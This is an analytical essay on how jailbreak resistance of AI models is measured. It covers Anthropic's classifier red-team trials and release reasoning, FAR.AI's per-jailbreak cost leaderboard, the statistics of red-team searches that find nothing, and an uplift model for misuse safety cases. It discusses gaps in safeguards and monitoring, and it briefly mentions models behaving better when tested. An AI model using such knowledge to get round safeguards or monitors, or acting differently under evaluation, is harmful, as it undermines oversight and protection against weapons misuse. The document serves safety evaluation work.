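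The invited trial had fewer participants than the demonstration, but they spent more time on it, averaging about 26 hours each (4,720 hours among 183 people). Their failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence of resistance to persistent individuals than the same number of hours from the demonstration would be. However, the system tested refused so many requests that the result is a poor guide to how a usable product would perform. Anthropic could improve the estimates from both tests without running a new one. A statistician could use its logs of how long each participant worked and how far they got to estimate the chance of success after 10, 30 or 50 hours, accounting for those who gave up early.

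### The standard for release

When Claude Opus 4 was released, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (since rewritten, in 2026) set the safeguards a model needed according to its capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the model had performed clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger.

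ASL-3 has a Security Standard, which guards against the theft of model weights, and a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse. The Deployment Standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To meet it, the company must map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams, repair weaknesses promptly, monitor the system in use, vet any customers who get relaxed safeguards, and do the same on other companies' platforms. The red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

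None of this specifies how many hours of attack the safeguards must withstand, and Anthropic did not add a figure when it applied the standard. It considered a precise target hard to identify because nobody can yet base an estimate of the risk on real-world statistics. Anthropic therefore adopted a "largely qualitative" reading, which meant finding the most likely ways a model could help someone build such a weapon and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. When the company wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the goal was to change that. By this measure, 50 hours of skilled work is a clear improvement, but that does not show that 50 hours is enough.

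Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because it assumed, after consulting biosecurity experts, that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company said in its release announcement that the measures are not intended to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts.

### From red-team hours to a release

The hours from the demonstration could not directly support the release, because Anthropic had measured them on a different system. The classifiers for Claude Opus 4 were smaller and refused fewer harmless requests. According to a footnote in Anthropic's activation report, they also initially covered only biological weapons, whereas every question in the demonstration was about chemical weapons.

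Anthropic partly filled this gap with automated tests, using attacks that had obtained detailed answers in its earlier bounty programme. The classifiers from the earlier trials stopped 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones stopped 98.3%, so the new classifiers missed about a quarter as many. But people had designed those attacks to beat an earlier version, and a human attacker would adapt to the new one. The tests show that the new classifiers were better against old attacks, which is weaker than showing that a person would need another 50 hours to break them.

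Before launch, Anthropic also ran a bounty on the new classifiers while they were protecting an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This and other red-teaming revealed what Anthropic called a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The company said it had remedies for all of them, but did not publish how long the testers had worked.

Anthropic then ran a small experiment to test how useful a jailbroken model would be. In it, 24 people with a technical education but no background in biology planned how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group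 an extra day because of technical problems.

With eight people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would give the same result. Later tests on difficult science questions supported that warning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, while another lowered it to 49%. Guessing would yield about 25%, so the model kept only about a seventh of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and roughly half under the second.

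The remaining evidence concerned what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. Slower, more accurate classifiers would search stored conversations for attacks that the real-time ones had missed. Contractors would watch public forums and black markets, and a permanent bounty would pay between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did use red-team hours in a calculation here, dividing the top prize by 50 hours to get a wage of $520 an hour. That wage depends on success, and four top prizes spread over the demonstration's 3,700 hours would come to about $28 an hour.

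Anthropic expected to fix jailbreaks quickly once it learned of them. In a test, it generated variations on attacks from the first half of the invited trial and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Refusals on one set of harmless biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though deployment could take days. In practice, Anthropic expected many repairs to take 1 to 10 days, and those for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months.

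Based on all this, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest the reports come to a quantitative criterion. It concerns time of exposure, which depends on how often jailbreaks become public and how long each one lasts.

The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in a week. If one became public every week, Anthropic would have to complete each repair in roughly 17 to 34 hours for the claim to hold, which is near the fast end of its range. The claim therefore depends on fewer people trying to find jailbreaks, on those who succeed reporting them, and on each repair making the next jailbreak harder. Anthropic gave reasons to expect all three. Classifiers that block only a narrow set of topics give most users little reason to attack them, the bounty rewards reporting, and defences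 against one kind of jailbreak often work against others.

Even if the claim is correct, one day in ten leaves about nine days of exposure over a three-month project, and one day in five leaves about 18. This matters little if the attacker needs advice throughout, but much more if he can gather a complete plan in a few days and then work from it. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might be able to gather a plan this way and said it had no confident view of how likely that was, but it left such attackers out of its main analysis.

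### Later versions of the classifiers

After the release, Anthropic kept attacking and redesigning its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues, all Anthropic employees, compared four versions. The first had separate classifiers for requests and answers, like the systems of early 2025. The second used an "exchange" classifier, which read the answer together with the request because some answers look harmless on their own. The third added a classifier that used little compute to screen every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth used a linear probe for the first screen, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that takes almost no compute.

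Bounty participants tried to get each version to answer eight questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to at least six of them with half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal among them | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
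| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large, and Anthropic no longer had to choose between a robust classifier that refused nearly half of all traffic and a usable one that nobody had tested with human attackers. There is weaker evidence that each version is harder to break than the last. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth version and found one high-risk jailbreak. If it had been as vulnerable as the first version, the same number of queries would have produced an average of 3.7 such jailbreaks, and one or none about 12% of the time.

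Participants found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in almost a million queries to the three newer versions combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the first. If all four versions were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. The later tests were probably harder for the newer versions to pass, because Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000 and showed participants some of the questions and scoring rules. But it also replaced half of the questions, and the new ones may have been easier or harder.

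The time that successful attackers needed hardly changed between the first version and the fourth. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the first version reported taking 27 hours on average. The single universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk jailbreaks of the third version took 33 hours on average, and the only one of the fourth took 30. There were too few jailbreaks to establish a trend, but these figures suggest that better classifiers reduced how often people succeeded more than they increased the time success took.

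The bounty results also did not reveal a weakness in the third version. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that defeated classifiers which had largely withstood 3,700 hours of human testing.

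### Ten hours in a weapons project

Critics of Anthropic's policy have argued that jailbreaking a model adds little work to a weapons project. They estimate that about ten hours is enough to jailbreak any current model. A person who works full-time on a weapon for three months spends about 500 hours, so a ten-hour jailbreak adds 2%, and even the demonstration's 50 hours add only 10%. They argue that this would hardly deter anyone serious enough to attempt the rest of the project. The critics accept that Anthropic may have met its own standard, but they consider that standard too low.

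Defenders of the policy replied that the critics' example concerned a chemical weapon, while the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered only biological ones. They also said the classifiers of 2026 were much better, and asked for evidence that anyone could still get help on a single biological topic without much effort. They conceded that the focus on universal jailbreaks is hard to justify against a group that can develop its own.

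The point about scope is a valid reply to the example, but it also narrows the assurance, because people seeking help with chemical weapons faced weaker protection at launch. The point about newer classifiers is partly right because success has become rarer, but 30 hours is still a small part of a weapons project for those who do succeed.

Monitoring is a better reason to expect an attacker to fail than the number of hours an attack takes. Participants in the demonstration held about 80 chats per hour, so 50 hours of work would leave about 4,000 conversations in Anthropic's records, many of them blocked. If Anthropic could link those conversations to one person, an attacker outside a contest would risk losing the account or being investigated long before finishing. The public versions of the May 2025 reports don't include a rate at which monitoring catches such people, so nobody outside the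 company can tell how much monitoring adds to the safety margin.

Anthropic had another reason to think that private jailbreaks were unlikely to matter. An attacker who needs help for months has to find a jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other testers do, because Anthropic can fix it once they report it. This reasoning holds if attackers and testers tend to find the same few weaknesses. If there are many weaknesses, a private jailbreak could keep working for the whole project, and none of the trials measured how many there are.

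The objection is therefore strongest when attackers are skilled, because 50 hours provides almost no safety margin against them. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 threshold mainly to address less capable people with a basic technical education. Most of them would have to get a jailbreak from someone else, so their chances of success depend less on how many hours it took to find than on how long it keeps working after it becomes public.

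## FAR.AI's price per jailbreak, and what a search that finds nothing proves

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures attack effort in dollars. In July 2026 it published the AI Security Leaderboard, which compares the leading models of four developers. Its automated search found universal jailbreaks of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58 each, and of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices are clear evidence that some safeguards were cheap to defeat, but the null results are harder to interpret. A search that finds nothing only puts an upper limit on how common working attacks are among those it could have tried.

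### How FAR.AI searched

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a program that combines them. The program drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model.

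The test set contained 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so testing had three rounds. An attack had to work on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on three quarters of all 72. An attack that passed the last round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

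| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience raised the share of attacks that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both searches did best against the same models and domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the weaknesses that the random search had found, but more efficiently.

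A language model scored the answers for compliance, relevance and detail. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the model had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts in the table are probably too low. Its error rates on Gemini's and Grok's answers were similar, so the comparison between those two should hold.

The comparison between domains is less secure because the scorer missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed a third for every attack, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% and never count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten did count as universal in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the scorer may be part of the reason the cost tables of Timm and colleagues list no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four newer models. Better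 protection is probably another reason. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without any jailbreak, each of the four developers' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything, whereas Gemini's blocked none of the cyber requests.

### What the prices include

The $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing FAR.AI's spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Spending depends on the developer's price per query, the length of the model's answers, and how many attacks survive the first round, since those need more queries. Gemini's price per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's, but FAR.AI found only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok, and the rest of the gap comes from Gemini being more expensive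 to test. On this measure, a developer could make its model look twice as secure by doubling what it charges for queries.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the average over dozens does not show what the first would cost. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who goes through the candidates one at a time, drops those that fail a quick screen on 8 requests, confirms the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

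price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy.

The redundancy factor is 1 if the working attacks have nothing in common and grows as they become more similar. Similar attacks raise the price because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated weaknesses. Outside biology, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 for a jailbreak of Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for one of Gemini. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

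All of these methods rank the models in the same order, but they can reverse the order of the domains. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. But for the attacker who screens candidates and stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains, at $206. The post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report does not support this. It lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology, and most attacks that random search found worked in only one domain.

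FAR.AI calculated its prices for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they exclude the labour of building it, and they also exclude the red-teamer's experience. An experienced red-teamer would probably break Grok at the first or second attempt and spend most of the money confirming that the attack was reliable. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful. It cites evidence that jailbreaks now reduce capable models' accuracy only slightly, but it did not measure this on the models it ranked.

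### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet the standard, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Unlike the ratings for safes, the standard doesn't specify how many hours or dollars of attack effort the safeguards must withstand.

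Timm and colleagues call this a minimum because a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other developers already defend against with publicly described methods, such as independent filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity. Passing shows only that the model withstood a particular set of fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to the target's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The excluded methods include the automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

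A pass may also become less informative over time. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report, so they can now train their safeguards on the attacks it contains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests models before release for many frontier developers, and some safeguards may already have benefited from its methods. Such repairs are useful, but passing the same test afterwards is weaker evidence that a model can resist attacks its developer has not seen.

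FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. The July edition appears to be the only one so far, and by December 2026 all four developers had newer models.

### What 1,500 failures show

Suppose that each attack drawn from some pool works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

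p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is nearly 3. For 1,500 failed attempts, it gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than 5%.

However, the red-teamer chose 500 of FAR.AI's attacks by hand, so those are not a random sample. The 1,000 random attacks alone give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of attacks that work. In a pool of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could still be working jailbreaks, so a search of this size that finds nothing cannot show that there are none.

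The bound also applies only to combinations from FAR.AI's pool. The 1,000 failures are far from independent evidence about attacks in general, because every attack uses one of the same 23 basic strategies. If a developer has trained its classifiers to recognise all 23, every combination may fail for the same reason, and failures after the first few dozen add almost no evidence. Counting strategies instead of attacks gives 23 failures and an upper bound of 12%. That figure still assumes the strategies are a random sample of what attackers might try, but FAR.AI took most of them from public sources, and developers have had the most time and reason to block public strategies.

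The "over $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same rule. FAR.AI has already divided the amount it spent by three, so $14,200 is the lower bound on the mean cost of a jailbreak. A reader who mistook it for the total spent would divide by three again and wrongly put the bound at about $4,700.

Other features of the $14,200 bound do call for caution. It is the same for all four models wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, although the formula multiplies by each model's own price per query. It is also the same for an attacker who screens candidates on 8 requests and one who runs all 103 on every candidate. By the published formula, the first attacker should spend about 13 times less when nothing passes the screen, so if $14,200 is right for the second, the bound for the first would be roughly $1,100. The redundancy factor is based only on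 working attacks, so the bound does not account for strategies shared among the failed ones.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the rule puts a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average is $14,200 and the success rate is constant, half of all attackers succeed before spending $9,900. An organised group could afford $14,200, which is also well below the $35,000 top prize Anthropic has offered for a universal jailbreak.

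### How far a null result should change a belief

An upper bound says which success rates remain possible. Someone deciding on a release also wants to know how much a clean result should reduce the suspicion that a model is unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated rate of harmful answers, p. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n independent trials without a harmful answer, the ratio is

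Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a Λ of 1 leaves them unchanged.

None of the 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded. If the formula compares a success rate of 1.8%, as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with half that rate, this null result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 9,000. If it compares one in 1,000 with one in 2,000, Λ is 0.61, and the odds barely change. FAR.AI's search is therefore excellent evidence that Fable 5 is harder to break than Gemini, but poor evidence about how rare the remaining jailbreaks are.

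Kaur turns the formula around to find how many clean trials are needed. With r set to one half, the numbers are:

| Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe | Elevated rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The factor a decision-maker should demand depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand, testing must lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. This is feasible for common failures, but as failures get rarer, the test required soon becomes unrealistically large. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

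She also argues that a search that finds no harmful answers can be strong evidence. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would. If the suspected rate is below about 0.13%, the single harmful answer provides more.

The table assumes independent trials, which are easy to miscount in skilled red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, because all hundred depend on the same person's ideas. Kaur counts a second trial only if someone else starts from scratch, so the 183 active participants in Anthropic's invited trial count as at most 183 trials, however many queries they sent, and fewer if they exchanged ideas. FAR.AI's 500 hand-built attacks did not adapt to replies, but one person designed them all, so they share that person's blind spots.

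One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a red team's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign then gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would break the acceptable model 85% of the time instead of 10%, Λ is only 0.67. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

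Measuring the first percentage requires a positive control, a model known to be breakable. If the team cannot break the control, its failure to break the new model is weak evidence that the new model is safe. Controls are also expensive, because a precise estimate of the team's success rate takes many campaigns. A team that breaks the control in five campaigns out of five can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate exceeds 55%.

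FAR.AI's results on Grok and Gemini are a partial control. They show that its toolkit works on some commercial models, but not that it would find a weakness behind the layered classifiers of a better-protected model. A stronger control would be a model with such classifiers in which another team had already found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI could then report how often its toolkit finds the same jailbreak.

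Kaur's framework doesn't account for effort unless the tester includes it in the definition of success. The UK AI Security Institute, whose experts have broken every system they tested, could do this by counting a break as a success only if it happens within, say, ten hours.

Kaur lists further limits. The mathematics is elementary and decades old, the harm rates are assumptions, and the rate at which a team breaks acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. If a model recognised a test and behaved better during it, a null result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. The framework also fits accidental harm better than deliberate misuse, because ordinary users run into a failure at roughly the rate it occurs, while an attacker keeps searching until one prompt works, then reuses it.

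### Comparing success rates

A ranking such as FAR.AI's requires that the success rates mean the same thing for each model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for this. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, for example, would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately. To check either condition, a reader must know what counts as success, which requests the tester meant to cover, and what resources the attacker had.

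The number of tries per request shows how easily the first condition fails. Suppose one model always answers 10 out of 100 prohibited requests and always refuses the other 90, while a second model has a 10% chance of answering each request on any try. Attacks on both models succeed 10% of the time on a single try. If the attacker can try each request 25 times, the first model still answers only 10% of them, while the second answers about 93% at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the mechanism behind this in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they made the model's answers more random, the average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chances for individual prompts varied much more.

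FAR.AI's comparison meets the first condition fairly well, because it used the same attacks, requests, scorer and thresholds for all four models. However, FAR.AI first tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the others at high. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason longer, so this difference should have made the two that withstood the attacks easier to jailbreak. It is less clear that the comparison meets the second condition, because the scorer made errors in biology. FAR.AI also validated the scorer on samples from earlier Claude and GPT models, but these contained no successful jailbreaks, so they could not show how many the scorer misses on such models.

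Comparisons between organisations are much weaker. FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK institute each use a different standard for what counts as a universal jailbreak, so a price of $278 and a time of 7 hours can't be compared directly, even if the hours are converted to money using a wage.

Rankings also change with the kind of attack. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 self-funded benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, failing within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Google's previous flagship had been the second-easiest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. The newer model may be better protected, but the two tests measure different things. Prompt injection turns an agent against its user, while FAR.AI tested whether users could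 get prohibited help. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with fixed attacks would miss.

### Better attackers and a falling price

Red teams increasingly use language models to write their attacks, so the price of a jailbreak depends on the attacker's model as well as the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the refusals from 22 models with published weights, then used these models as attackers with four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests that the best method got the target to answer within 25 tries.

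More capable attackers succeeded more often. The rank correlation between an attacker's success and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was over 0.84. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's score and the target's. Attacks usually succeeded when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and success fell rapidly once the target was more capable.

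On the lower part of such a curve, each equal increase in the attacker's capability multiplies the success rate by about the same factor and so divides the price by that factor. Attackers get better tools while a deployed model stays the same, so the price should fall after release even if nobody discovers a new technique. Panfilov and colleagues warn that each new open model increases the risk to systems already in use. A red-team result should include the date and the attacking model, and the developer should repeat the test when a much stronger attacker becomes available.

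The curve also predicts that people will find it harder to jailbreak future models, since human ability stays roughly constant while the targets improve. That forecast is less convincing, because Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which does not measure skill at jailbreaking. Human experts also learn new methods and can use the latest models to help them.

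Capability explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability among Panfilov and colleagues' targets, but less than 10% of the differences in resistance between the models Davies and his team studied. The 83% excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than the curve predicts. Both findings can hold because Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from very small models to leading ones, and the effect of capability is easier to see over so wide a range. Release decisions mostly concern leading models, which are close together in capability, so differences in safeguards matter more. The four Llama models also suggest that safeguards matter, since Panfilov and colleagues attribute their robustness to heavy safety training. FAR.AI's results for two generations of Grok suggest the same. Grok 4.5 resisted biological attacks better than Grok 4.3 did, but random search found more universal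 jailbreaks on it overall.

### Switching to the weakest model

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends heavily on the weakest advanced models within reach. In July 2026, an attacker who could use any of the four models could get a jailbreak for $58, the lowest of the four prices, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had invested. Even an attacker who didn't know which model was weakest, and wasted $500 on each of the two strong models before turning to Grok, would have spent only about $1,060 in all.

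Fixing only the weakest model has a limited effect, because attackers can switch to the next weakest. If Grok had been as well protected as Claude Fable 5, the lowest price per jailbreak would have risen only to $278, the price for Gemini. This is the best argument for a common minimum standard. Bringing every developer up to the standard would raise the lowest price, but further improvement by a developer already above it would not.

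The $58 matters only if the weaker model can give the help the attacker needs, and FAR.AI did not test that. When a new model is far more capable than its rivals, an attacker who needs the extra capability has to break that model, so the effort required to break it is the relevant figure. That figure matters less as rivals catch up. In biology, FAR.AI's attacks produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so switching among them would not have helped someone who relied on those attacks. Models with published weights would remain an option, if they were capable enough.

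Switching to a weaker model also works differently for prompt injection, because the victim chooses the model. An attacker can look for victims who use a weak model but cannot make a particular victim switch to one. According to iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's results, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, and attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Companies that run such a model bear that risk however much it costs to break other models.

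The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks accounts for attackers' ability to switch models. It measures how much capability a jailbreak adds over existing tools, which, as Tom's Hardware explains, include other models with weaker safeguards. A jailbreak of one developer's model can therefore be rated less serious because a competitor has released a poorly protected model. This is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is dangerous as an argument for release. Two developers whose models are equally capable and have equally weak safeguards could each truthfully say that a jailbreak of their own model adds nothing, even though an attacker could use either one.

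## A safety case that turns red-team hours into estimated risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much harm a model is likely to cause after release, which nobody can tell from a time of 7 hours or a price of $278 alone. The paper, by researchers at Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical developer that measures how long its safeguards delay an attacker, estimates how many attackers would accept the delay, and converts the answer into expected harm per year. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the motive, which is that developers could make transparent decisions about release and access if they could set thresholds on how well safeguards perform.

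The calculation is simple, and it shows that the time to a first jailbreak can matter much less than the effort needed to get each further answer. The final risk figure is less reliable because it depends on guesses about attackers.

### The claim to defend

The developer wants to show that the protected assistant, a model it hosts, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars per year. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that it is too weak to help anyone cause harm.

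The safety case also narrows the threat. Experts first have to conclude that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known path to harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer would need a separate argument about skilled groups, who fall outside this definition.

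The first of the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is defining the threat. The second is listing the safeguards, which the institute divides into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The hypothetical developer has all three. It uses refusal training and classifiers, checks customers' identities and bans abusers, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

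### Measuring the delay

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project, in the proportions an attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards never see these requests, so they cannot tune the safeguards to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it must justify this, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the milder requests.

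The red team consists of contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and members of the public who join through a bounty programme. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for demonstrating more risk, while bounty hunters earn money only for requests they fulfil. Contractors should own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder profits if the attack fails and the release goes ahead. Testers may use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale online, and can attempt the requests in any order. Each answer they submit receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant).

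The result is a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. Suppose two testers each need 7 hours to get the first request fulfilled. One then gets the rest fulfilled within a day, while the other needs 7 more hours for each. The usual measure of expert time could be the same for both, but their curves would be very different.

Banning testers would stop their searches and make the results erratic, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by looking for ways around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that are illegal to try. If a jailbreak took 7 hours and would have led to five bans, and replacing each account takes 10 hours, it enters the curve as 57 hours. The usual expert-hours figures omit this added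 time whenever the developer exempts testers from bans.

Daily repairs would also limit testers less than novices, because a novice can use only a few answers a day, while a tester with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next repair. The developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. At the end, it merges the testers' curves and extrapolates them into a distribution of the time attackers would need.

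### From hours to expected harm

The developer then puts this distribution into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Its quantities are:

- T, the time an attacker is willing to invest in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t)
- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t with no assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one
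- r, the number of requests the attacker has made so far
- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant
- E(r), the total extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, a random quantity that comes from the red-team curves

In each case, the risk is

R = aD ∫₀^∞ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

with the matching success curve in place of p. The integral multiplies the share of attackers who invest each length of time by their chance of success, and adds up the results. It gives the probability that a typical attempt succeeds. The uplift is the difference the protected assistant makes:

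U = R_post − R_none.

One more equation brings in the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

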